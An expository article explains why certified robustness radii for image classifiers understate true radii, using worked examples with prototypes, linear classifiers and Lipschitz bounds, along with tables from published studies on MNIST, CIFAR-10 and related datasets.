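# Why certified robustness radii are conservative, and when a classifier stays accurate beyond them

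## What a certified radius claims and what it leaves open

Robustness certification is the branch of machine learning concerned with proving that no small change to a given input can alter a given classifier's output. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the class with the highest score. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, an adversary can usually make a network misclassify a photograph it had classified correctly, using changes too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Many defences withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against stronger ones later. This is the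 main reason for wanting proofs, which cover every change up to a stated size, including changes that nobody has thought to try.

Any such proof needs a measure of the perturbation's size. An image with n pixel values is a list of n numbers, and a perturbation δ is a second list of n numbers added to the first. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, the maximum of |δᵢ|. In two dimensions, the points within a given ℓ2 distance of an input form a disc, and those within a given ℓ∞ distance form a square. An ℓ2 limit lets an adversary change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, Cohen and colleagues calculate, an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 steps each, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel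 separately, so every pixel can change by the full amount at once.

A guarantee under one distance measure may imply little under another. An ℓ2 guarantee up to size R implies an ℓ∞ guarantee only up to R/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions. For the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, that is R/28. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured perturbations with LPIPS, a distance that tracks human judgements of similarity. They proved its predictions correct and stable for 40.5% of the test images, but the same classifier got none right under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255.

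### Three radii around one input

For a given classifier, input and norm, the true radius is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Papers also call it the minimal adversarial perturbation, the minimum adversarial distortion or the sample margin. Computing it is usually infeasible for a large network, but there are ways to bound it from above and below.

From below come certificates. A certificate is a proof that the prediction is constant for every perturbation below a stated size, and the certified radius is the size up to which the proof holds. It can't exceed the true radius, because the proof would then cover a point where the prediction does change. From above come attacks, which search for a prediction-changing perturbation, typically by following the gradient of the network's scores. The size of the smallest one that the search turns up is the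 attack radius. It can't be less than the true radius, because no prediction-changing perturbation is that small. Hence

certified radius ≤ true radius ≤ attack radius.

In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) prove this chain for one family of classifiers. They also prove that the inequalities become equalities for some inputs, but this doesn't happen for most inputs. The slack is the amount by which the true radius exceeds the certified radius.

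When the true radius is unknown, experimenters can only compare the certified radius with the attack radius, the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation an attack finds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) makes this comparison for several networks on ten MNIST images, which is a small sample. The certified ℓ∞ radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack radii for networks with ordinary training or training on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times smaller for networks trained to be certifiable. These ratios are upper bounds on how much the certified radii understate the true ones, since the attacks may have missed smaller perturbations.

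*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) defines the certification gap at size ε as the share of correctly classified points whose certified radius is at most ε and whose attack radius is at least ε. At that size, these points have been neither proved robust nor successfully attacked.

### A sufficient condition, read backwards

A certificate with radius R guarantees that the prediction does not change if the perturbation is smaller than R. It guarantees nothing about larger perturbations, so the prediction might change just past R, at ten times R, or never.

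Keeping a perturbation smaller than the certified radius R is sufficient to keep the prediction constant, but it isn't necessary. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) calls a certificate "exact" when its condition is both sufficient and necessary for robustness. When a method fails to certify an input, either a harmful perturbation exists or the method is too loose to rule one out, and the failure alone doesn't show which (*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li, 2020).

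How much a failure to certify an input tells us depends on how often the method fails to certify safe inputs, which has been measured in one case. Saralajew and colleagues trained a nearest-prototype classifier, which assigns each input the class of the closest stored reference point, on MNIST. At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.58, they certified correct predictions for 34.4% of the test images. Voráček and Hein later computed the true radii of the same classifier and found that it was correct under every perturbation of that size for 67.1%. The original certificate therefore left 65.6% of the images uncovered, and treating those images as vulnerable would have been wrong for about half of them.

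Similarly, Lee and colleagues note that an attack's failure to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists, since another attack might succeed.

### Constant predictions and correct ones

A certificate establishes that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that prediction is correct. A classifier that returns "cat" for every input has an infinite true radius everywhere, even around images of lorries, which it misclassifies.

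Real classifiers show a milder version of this. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) certified a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. At ℓ2 size 0.14, the prediction was certified to stay constant for 70.06% of the images, but to be both constant and correct for only 56.08%. For about 14% of the images, the certificate therefore guaranteed that a wrong prediction would not change.

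Statements about performance therefore need quantities that combine stability with correctness, and three are in use.

- Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least r.
- Robust accuracy at r is the share that the classifier gets right under every perturbation of size up to r.
- Observed accuracy at r is the share that the classifier still gets right under those perturbations of size r that somebody actually tried.

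The three accuracies follow the same order as the radii: certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ observed accuracy. An input with a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least r also counts towards robust accuracy at r (leaving aside perturbations of size exactly r, where conventions differ). If the prediction stays correct under every perturbation up to that size, it also stays correct under the ones a tester tries, so the input counts towards observed accuracy too. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) says that certified accuracy can underestimate robustness and that evaluation by attack can overestimate it.

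Voráček and Hein collected both outer figures for several MNIST classifiers. The table gives percentages of test images for perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 1.58. The first row is their own prototype classifier, whose true radius they could compute. The other rows are neural networks trained with certification in mind.

| Classifier | Certified accuracy | Upper bound on robust accuracy | Difference between the two | Accuracy, no perturbation |
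|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC (prototypes) | 73.0 | 73.0 | 0 | 97.3 |
| GloRob | 62.8 | 81.9 | 19.1 | 97.0 |
| OrthConv | 61.0 | 75.5 | 14.5 | 98.1 |
| LocLip | 55.8 | 78.2 | 22.4 | 96.3 |
| BCP | 47.9 | 64.7 | 16.8 | 92.4 |
| CAP | 44.5 | 67.9 | 23.4 | 88.1 |

The prototype classifier has the highest certified accuracy, but it may not be the most robust of the six. Its robust accuracy is 73.0%. GloRob's is between 62.8% and 81.9%, so it could be well above or well below that, and the same is true of OrthConv and LocLip. We can only be sure that the prototype classifier is more robust than BCP and CAP, because their upper bounds are below 73%. A ranking by certified accuracy reflects both how robust the classifiers are and how easy their robustness is to prove.

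### Sound, complete and tight

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a radius larger than the true one, and complete if it certifies every safe radius. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) defines both properties formally for a single radius R. R is sound if every point within R of the input has the same prediction as the input, and complete if any larger ball around the input contains a point with a different prediction. A radius with both properties is the true radius.

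Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve without the other. A method that certifies radius zero for every input is sound, and one that certifies an infinite radius for every input is complete, but neither is useful. Users want soundness with as little slack as possible. Li and colleagues report that complete certification of neural networks is NP-complete, so methods for large networks normally give up completeness and keep soundness. Methods that rely on random sampling are sound only up to a stated confidence level, 1 − α.

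The soundness proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round, so the guarantee can fail in an actual program. Jin and colleagues searched for adversarial examples just inside the radii that real implementations had computed. When they measured the perturbations in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network. Under a stricter measurement the rates were lower but not zero. Subtracting a small constant from the radius doesn't reliably fix this, so they propose interval arithmetic, which keeps track of the rounding error. The problem matters to anyone who relies on the guarantee at the very edge of the radius, but it doesn't explain why classifiers stay accurate far beyond it, since this kind of rounding makes the computed radius too large.

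The word "tight" causes the most confusion. A bound is tight if nobody can improve it using the same information, but it may still be far from the true value for a particular classifier. Saralajew and colleagues call their certified radius tight because it equals the true radius for some inputs. The same certificate covered 34.4% of the MNIST images when the correct figure was 67.1%.

### Two prototypes, worked by hand

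The simplest version of that certificate shows how a tight bound can be so far off. Suppose a classifier has two prototypes, (0, 0) for class A and (2, 0) for class B, and gives every point the class of the nearer prototype. The input (0, 3) is at distance 3 from the first prototype and √(2² + 3²) = √13 ≈ 3.61 from the second, so the classifier returns A.

Now add a perturbation of ℓ2 size r. By the triangle inequality, the distance to the first prototype can grow by at most r, to 3 + r, and the distance to the second can shrink by at most r, to √13 − r. The prediction can't change as long as 3 + r is less than √13 − r, which means as long as

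r < (√13 − 3)/2 ≈ 0.30.

The certified radius is half the difference between the two distances. Saralajew and colleagues prove the general formula. Evaluating it takes almost no extra computation because the classifier already computes both distances.

The points at equal distance from both prototypes form the vertical line through (1, 0). The input (0, 3) is at distance 1 from that line, so its true radius is 1, and the certificate covers less than a third of that distance.

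The loss comes from using the triangle inequality twice. Each bound is correct and can be reached, but no single perturbation of this input reaches both. To lengthen the first distance by the full r, the perturbation must point straight up, away from (0, 0). To shorten the second by the full r, it must point down and to the right, towards (2, 0). The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary goes sideways, to (1, 3), where both distances are √10 ≈ 3.16. It lengthens the first distance by only 0.16 and shortens the second by only 0.44, while the proof allows for a change of 1 in each.

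The general case takes a few lines. Let d1 be the distance from the input to the nearer prototype, d2 the distance to the other one, and D the distance between the prototypes. For any point, take the squared distance to the farther prototype minus the squared distance to the nearer one. The quadratic terms cancel, so this quantity varies linearly from point to point, and it falls by 2D per unit of distance along the direct route to the boundary. At the input it equals d2² − d1², and at the boundary it equals zero. The true radius is therefore

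(d2² − d1²)/(2D) = (d2 − d1)(d2 + d1)/(2D),

which is the formula that Voráček and Hein use. Dividing by the certified radius, (d2 − d1)/2, leaves

true radius / certified radius = (d1 + d2)/D.

In the example, the ratio is (3 + √13)/2 ≈ 3.30. It is never below 1, because going from one prototype to the other through the input can't be shorter than going directly. It equals 1 exactly when the input lies on the segment between the prototypes. There, moving directly away from one prototype also means moving directly towards the other, so a real perturbation can produce the worst case assumed in the proof. Away from the segment, the ratio has no upper limit. As the input moves up the vertical axis, the boundary stays at distance 1, while the certified radius falls from 1 at (0, 0) to 0.30 at (0, 3) and 0.033 at (0, 30).

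Trained classifiers have many prototypes and far more dimensions, but the loss is of a similar order. For an MNIST classifier with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein report a mean certified ℓ2 radius of 0.39 from the triangle inequality and a mean true radius of 1.99, about five times as large. For the same classifier, using the exact distance to the boundary between pairs of prototypes raised the certified mean to 1.86. Also requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1, which rules out some of the nearest boundary points, raised it to 1.96. The triangle inequality doesn't always lose this much. For a different classifier that compares images by ℓ∞ distance, the mean certified radius was 0.3545 with the triangle inequality and 0.3616 with the best of their bounds.

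### Where slack comes from, and what is not slack

One source of slack is a loose inequality in the proof, which makes the certified radius smaller than the available information can justify. A tighter proof can remove this slack. For randomized smoothing, earlier researchers proved certified radii from the probabilities with which the classifier returns each class under noise. Cohen and colleagues later proved a larger radius from the same probabilities.

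Slack can also remain when every step of the proof is as sharp as possible, because the proof omits facts about the classifier. The two-prototype certificate, for example, uses d1 and d2 but not D. If only the distances 3 and √13 are known, the prototypes could lie on opposite sides of the input, on one straight line with it, and the boundary would then be 0.30 away. No larger radius can be proved from the two distances alone, which is why the bound counts as tight. If D is also known, the exact radius can be computed directly, and the same inequality looks loose. Whether the slack comes from the inequality or from missing information therefore depends partly on which facts the proof is allowed to use. Lee and colleagues give another example, in which a guarantee for arbitrary classifiers becomes larger once the proof can use the fact that the classifier is a decision tree.

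Finite sampling is a third source of conservatism, but only for certificates based on random samples. A classifier that returns the same class everywhere has an infinite true radius, but Cohen and colleagues show that any finite number of samples can certify only a finite radius, because the samples can't rule out a small probability of another class.

A classifier can also appear accurate beyond its certified radius, even when that radius is exact, because the tests did not try the worst perturbation. In the two-prototype example, the true radius is 1. A tester who moves the input (0, 3) only up and down will never see an error at any size, since every point on the vertical axis is nearer to (0, 0) than to the other prototype. A tester who picks directions at random will see some errors beyond the true radius, but few at sizes just above it. At size 2, which is twice the true radius and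 more than six times the certified one, only directions within 60 degrees of the horizontal line towards the boundary carry the input across it, so two thirds of all directions leave the prediction unchanged.

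## A linear classifier: the exact radius, and random noise far beyond it

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each input dimension, and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the class, so the boundary between the two classes is flat. The classifier with two prototypes is an example, because the difference between the two squared distances is a linear function of the input. A linear classifier has an exact certified radius, so a loose proof cannot explain any accuracy beyond it.

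Suppose the score is positive. A perturbation δ changes it by w·δ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality w·δ is at least −‖w‖‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. The score therefore stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

The proof uses only one inequality, and some perturbation makes it an equality. Moving the input a distance t directly against w lowers the score by exactly t‖w‖, so a positive score reaches zero at t = |w·x + b|/‖w‖ and turns negative just past it. If the score starts negative, the same argument works with a move along w. The certified radius, the true radius and the radius of the best attack are therefore equal.

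For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the input (3, 4), the score is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the radius is 20/5 = 4. A step of length 4 in the direction opposite to w leads to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

With more than two classes, each class k has its own weights wₖ and score fₖ. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives the distance to the boundary between the predicted class j and a rival k as |fₖ − fⱼ|/‖wₖ − wⱼ‖. The true radius is the smallest such distance over all rivals. These formulas are exact only without rounding. An attack by Jin and colleagues that exploits rounding errors succeeded in up to 23% of cases on a linear classifier trained on MNIST.

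For ℓ∞ perturbations, only the norm of w changes. If each coordinate can move by at most r, the largest possible drop in the score is r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which an adversary achieves by moving every coordinate by the full r in the harmful direction. The sum in brackets is the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁, which mathematicians call the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, and the true ℓ∞ radius is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁.

In the example, the exact ℓ∞ radius is 20/7 ≈ 2.86. Converting the ℓ2 radius with the general rule R/√n gives 4/√2 ≈ 2.83, which is valid but slightly too small.

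### Random noise at several times the radius

The adversary's perturbation points straight at the boundary, but a random one almost never does. Suppose a perturbation of ℓ2 size r has a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. The squares of its d components sum to r², so by symmetry each averages r²/d. This holds in any coordinate system, including one with an axis along w. A random perturbation therefore typically moves the input only about r/√d towards or away from the boundary. The rest of the perturbation is parallel to the boundary and doesn't affect the score.

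For large d, the component along w closely follows a normal distribution with standard deviation r/√d. If the true radius is R, the chance of a flip is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds R√d/r. The table gives this chance for an input with R = 1 and d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, so √d = 28. The last column gives an upper bound, ½(1 − R²/r²)^(d/2), that Sutton, Zhou and colleagues proved in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r. In 784 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so the two kinds of noise are almost the same.

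| Size r | Typical movement along w | Chance of a flip | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | about 1 in 100 million | 6 in 100 million |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.71 | 8% | 19% |
| 28 | 1.00 | 16% | 30% |

Suppose a test uses 10,000 images, each with a true radius of 1 and perturbed once at random. At r = 5 the test would almost certainly show no errors, although an adversary could change the classification of every image with a perturbation of size just over 1. Accuracy would be about 99.7% at r = 10 and about 92% at r = 20. It would never fall below 50%, however large the noise, because half of all directions lead away from the boundary.

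Random testing is therefore a poor way to estimate the true radius. At r = 5, a tester would need about 100 million draws to expect a single flip. Sutton and colleagues point out that the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

The result depends on R not shrinking as the dimension d grows, because the chance of a flip depends on R√d/r. If R falls in proportion to 1/√d, that chance no longer changes with the dimension. Sutton and colleagues construct a case in which typical distances to the boundary shrink towards zero and random noise causes errors at a constant rate in any dimension.

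The factor √d does not always carry over to the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the noise randomly adds or subtracts r at each pixel. The score then typically changes by r‖w‖, while the ℓ∞ radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁, so random noise has to exceed the radius by a factor of about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖ before flips become common. That ratio is √d if all the weights have the same size. It is 1 if the classifier depends on a single pixel, so half of all random perturbations then cause a flip as soon as r passes the radius.

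### When the boundary is curved

The 2015 paper *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* derived a formal relation between random and worst-case robustness for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard extended it to curved boundaries and to noise that is only partly random. They draw a random subspace of m dimensions and let an adversary choose the worst perturbation within it. When m equals the input dimension d, this is an ordinary attack, and when m = 1, the adversary can only move along one random line. For a linear classifier, the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the prediction has, with high probability, a norm of about √(d/m) times the true radius.

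An adversary who can optimise even a little therefore needs a much smaller perturbation. In 784 dimensions, a perturbation along a single random line must be on the order of 28 times the true radius to change the prediction. If the adversary can optimise over 49 random dimensions, about 4 times the radius is enough. The accuracy at r = 5 in the table holds for purely random noise, but would not hold against this limited optimisation.

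For a curved boundary, the same scaling holds if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature with balls. At each boundary point they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one class's region, on whichever side gives the smaller ball. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0 and a spherical one of radius R has κ = 1/R. Their condition is

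κ × (true radius) ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is at least 1 and depends on m and on the failure probability they allow. For one random line in 784 dimensions, the smallest ball must have a radius at least 3,920 times the input's distance to the boundary.

The condition is so strict because random noise moves the input much farther sideways, parallel to the boundary, than toward it. Noise large enough to reach a flat boundary at distance R typically moves the input about R√d sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with curvature κ bends by about κs²/2, which here is κR²d/2. The flat calculation holds only if this bend is small compared with R, so κR has to be small compared with 2/d.

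The curvature condition is sufficient but not necessary. One sharp bend anywhere on the boundary between two classes violates it, even if the bend is far from the input. Corners where the boundaries of several pairs of classes meet don't violate the condition, because it applies to each pair separately. According to the paper, weaker conditions are enough when the shape of the boundary is known.

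The same paper also measured the required perturbations on four image networks, averaging over 1,000 images for each. In subspaces from d/4 down to d/100 dimensions, the average was within 10% of the √(d/m) prediction. This is good evidence that the networks' decision boundaries are fairly flat near typical images, but the measurements don't test a single random direction.

Sutton and colleagues tested purely random noise on networks that each distinguished two classes. For every test image on which a gradient attack had succeeded, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the attack radius. The table gives the share of these images for which at least one draw changed the network's classification, as a median over the two-class problems.

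| Data set | 2 × attack radius | 5 × | 10 × |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (784 dimensions) | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |

These numbers support the general claim, but they don't match a flat boundary. If the boundary were flat and the attack radius were the true radius, 2,000 draws at five times that radius would flip about 0.002% of the Fashion MNIST images, and at ten times about 99%. On CIFAR-10, the same assumptions predict about 0.003% at ten times the radius, but the measured figure is 41%. Curvature could explain the difference. So could attacks that missed smaller perturbations, because the noise would then be a larger multiple of the true radius than the table lists. An attack radius 1.6 times too large on every image would be enough to explain the 41%. The √d factor helps explain why random noise does so little harm, but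 the effect on a particular network still has to be measured.

### One small margin sets the figure for the whole data set

A guarantee can also cover a whole data set instead of one input, by stating that no prediction changes if every perturbation is smaller than R. The largest such R is the smallest true radius in the set, so the single input closest to the boundary determines it.

Suppose that in a set of 10,000 images in 784 dimensions, one image has a true radius of 1 and all the others have a radius of 3. The guarantee for the whole set ends at 1, which is exact for the set as a whole but very conservative for nearly every image in it. At r = 2, an adversary can still flip only one image, so robust accuracy is 99.99%. Under random noise of size 20, twenty times the guaranteed radius, the image with the small radius flips 8% of the time, and each of the others flips about once in 75,000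 draws. A tester who perturbs every image once would expect about 0.2 errors and would see none four times out of five.

This happens in real data too. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. One training image appears twice with different labels, so the smallest distance between classes is zero. After they removed three of the 73,257 training images (both copies and one very noisy image), the smallest ℓ∞ distance was 0.094.

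### Classes less than 2r apart

The distance between classes limits how robust any classifier can be. If two inputs of different classes lie less than 2r apart, their midpoint is less than r from each, so an adversary can move either input there. The classifier returns only one class at the midpoint, which is wrong for at least one of the two inputs, so it cannot be robust at radius r on both.

The converse also holds. Suppose every two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, and let the classifier give each point the class of the nearest possible input. A perturbation smaller than r leaves an input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct. Yang and colleagues call such data r-separated and prove that a classifier can have perfect robust accuracy at r on it.

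When only some inputs are too close to the other class, one can count the unavoidable errors. Suppose two classes are equally common and a share p of each can be matched one to one with inputs of the other class less than 2r away. Every matched pair forces at least one error, so the error under attack is at least p/2. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) makes this idea exact by proving that the minimum total cost of matching the two classes, under a suitable cost function, determines the lowest error under attack that any classifier can reach.

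Yang and colleagues measured ℓ∞ separations on four image data sets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The table compares them with the perturbation sizes typically used in attacks. The largest r at which a perfect classifier for the training set can exist is half the smallest distance between classes in that set.

| Data set | Typical attack size | Smallest distance, training to training | Half of it | Smallest distance, test to training |
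|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

On all four data sets, half the separation exceeds the typical attack size, by a factor of 1.5 on SVHN and 18 on Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes). Overlap between these images therefore can't explain why trained networks fail under attacks of the usual size. Other kinds of data are not always so well separated. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, published in 2021, examined 13 data sets and found eight fully separated. In the other five, eliminating near-identical pairs with different labels required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. These were mostly data sets whose features had been reduced to yes-or-no values.

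Separation shows that a robust classifier exists, but a particular accurate classifier may not be robust. *CÆNL* (2026) gives an example with four points in the plane, two at horizontal position 1/4 and two at 3/4. A vertical boundary halfway between them has a true radius of 1/4 at every point, the largest that the separation allows. The paper also constructs networks that give the same scores as this robust classifier on all four points but have narrow spikes beside them, so that arbitrarily small perturbations flip all four predictions. No measurement on the unperturbed points can distinguish these networks from the robust one.

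Learning a robust classifier from data can also require many examples. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) studies classes that some linear classifier separates with a margin. It proves that, for some of these distributions, the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier grows in proportion to the dimension, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not.

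### From measured images to unseen ones

Yang and colleagues state that their distances describe the images in the data sets, not the full distribution the images came from. Two classes may come very close or overlap in places that a sample of tens of thousands of images misses. Yang and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, because the test images were also far from training images of other classes. That distance is reasonable evidence for high robust accuracy on similar images, but it can't establish perfect accuracy on all of them.

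*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that classifiers can withstand large perturbations. It assumes that images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns k independent normal random numbers into an image. If the image changes by at most L for each unit of change in those numbers, and no class makes up more than half the images, then a perturbation of size 2L is enough to change the label of more than 80% of the images, whatever the classifier. If k = 100, L = 1 and a typical image has a norm of about √k, that perturbation is about a fifth of the norm.

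The result depends heavily on the assumption. A continuous generator can turn an image of one class gradually into an image of another, so the classes can't have a gap between them. The paper concludes that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, smooth generators with many random inputs can't be the right model of natural images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) treats this as an empirical question. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension, and this condition is sufficient if the classes are also separated.

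For CIFAR-10, two estimates disagree. The measured separation allows perfect robust accuracy on the sampled images for ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than 0.106, while *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* gives an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy. That bound comes from estimating each class's whole distribution by spreading some probability around every sampled image. This can reveal real overlap between classes that the sample misses or introduce false overlap, and in 3,072 dimensions the result depends heavily on how widely the probability is spread. Neither estimate shows how robust a classifier could be on new photographs.

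Class overlap limits robust accuracy less when the perturbations are random. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that only have to be right for most perturbations of a given size. Overlap still limits their accuracy, but the paper proves that the limit corresponds to worst-case robustness within a much smaller neighbourhood of each input.

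## Lipschitz certificates: bounding how fast a network's output can change

The score of a linear classifier changes by at most ‖w‖ per unit of distance, and dividing the score by that rate gives the exact radius. A neural network's score has different slopes in different places, but a limit on the steepest slope still yields a certificate. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

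for every pair of inputs x and x′. If one value of L satisfies this, so does every larger one, and the smallest valid value gives the largest certificate.

Suppose a network chooses between two classes by the sign of f(x), and f(x) is positive. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r lowers the score by at most Lr, so the score stays positive as long as r is less than f(x)/L. The same argument works for a negative score, so the certified radius is

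|f(x)| / L.

With L = ‖w‖, this is the linear classifier's exact radius. For any other network, the proof assumes that the score falls towards the boundary at the steepest rate found anywhere.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, the network returns a list of scores, and L limits the ℓ2 length of the change in the whole list. The margin M is the highest score minus the second highest. Suppose a perturbation of size r lowers the highest score by a and raises a rival's by b. The list changes by at most Lr, so a² + b² is at most (Lr)². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b both equal Lr/√2, and it then equals √2·L·r. Hence the condition that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*: the prediction can't change as long as

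M > √2·L·r,

which makes the certified radius M/(√2·L). With scores of 3, 1 and 0.5 and L = 4, the margin is 2 and the radius is 2/5.66 ≈ 0.35.

The factor √2 covers the case in which one perturbation lowers the top score and raises the rival score equally fast. The weights of the last layer often rule this out. If score k is the product of a weight vector wₖ and the previous layer's output, the gap between scores j and k changes at a rate of at most L′‖wⱼ − wₖ‖, where L′ is a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers together. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this bound in their experiments because it never gives a smaller radius than the bound with √2.

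### Multiplying the layers

Finding the smallest valid L for a network is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. The cheap substitute is to bound each layer separately. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds constants, and applies an activation function such as relu(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. The added constants cancel when we subtract one output from another. The matrix stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖, which is its largest singular value. The relu function never increases the distance between two numbers. The layer's constant is therefore at most ‖W‖, and for layers in sequence the constants multiply:

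L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₘ‖.

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) turn this derivation into a program with a machine-checked proof of correctness, after finding faults in the code of an earlier certifier. The norms need computing only once per network. Certifying an input then takes a single ordinary evaluation of the network, which is the method's main attraction.

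### A constant function with a certified radius of 1/2

The product can be badly wrong even for two hidden units. Consider

f(x) = 1 + relu(x) − relu(x).

The output is 1 for every x, so the prediction never changes and the true radius is infinite. The first layer has weights (1, 1), with norm √2, and turns x into the pair (x, x). The second layer multiplies the pair by (1, −1), which also has norm √2. The product of the two norms is 2, so the certified radius is 1/2.

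Both norms are correct, and each layer can stretch a vector by √2. But the first layer only produces differences along the direction (1, 1), which the second layer maps to zero. The second layer stretches by √2 only along (1, −1). As in the example with two prototypes, where the triangle inequality gave a loose bound, each worst case is possible but no input produces both at once.

The error has no upper limit. Multiplying both output weights by 100 leaves the function unchanged, but raises the product to 200 and shrinks the certified radius to 1/200. Merging the two identical hidden units into one, with an output weight of 1 − 1 = 0, makes the product zero and the certified radius infinite. The product therefore depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the function itself. Methods that analyse the layers together can give tighter bounds for the same network.

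### Two further losses

Even the smallest valid L can leave a lot of slack. A slightly different network shows why:

g(x) = 1 − relu(x) + 0.9·relu(x − 0.5).

The network's score is 1 for every x up to 0. It then falls at a rate of 1 until x = 0.5 and at a rate of 0.1 after that, reaching zero at x = 5.5. The product of the layer norms is about 1.90, while the exact Lipschitz constant is 1.

| Basis of the radius | Input x = −10 | Input x = 0 |
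|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Exact global constant | 1 | 1 |
| Exact local constant | 10 | 1 |
| True radius | 15.5 | 5.5 |

A global constant bounds the slope everywhere, including far from the input. A local constant bounds it only within some distance ρ of the input, and it certifies the smaller of ρ and |g(x)|/L, because the slope may be steeper farther out. Around x = −10 the function is flat for a distance of 10, so the local constant is 0 and the certified radius is 10. The global constant certifies a radius of only 1 there, because it accounts for a slope that begins 10 units away.

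At x = 0 the local constant doesn't help, because the steep part begins right at the input. The score falls at slope 1 for only the first half unit, but the certificate assumes that slope continues until the score reaches zero. It therefore certifies only up to x = 1, although the real boundary is at 5.5. A more precise L can't remove this gap, because a single number can't describe a slope that changes along the way.

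Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated all three losses on a small image network, trained first in the ordinary way and then separately with their method, which rewards large certified radii. Each figure in the table is the factor by which the radius would grow without the corresponding loss.

| Training | Product instead of global constant | Global instead of local constant | Steepest slope assumed up to the boundary |
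|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz-margin | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

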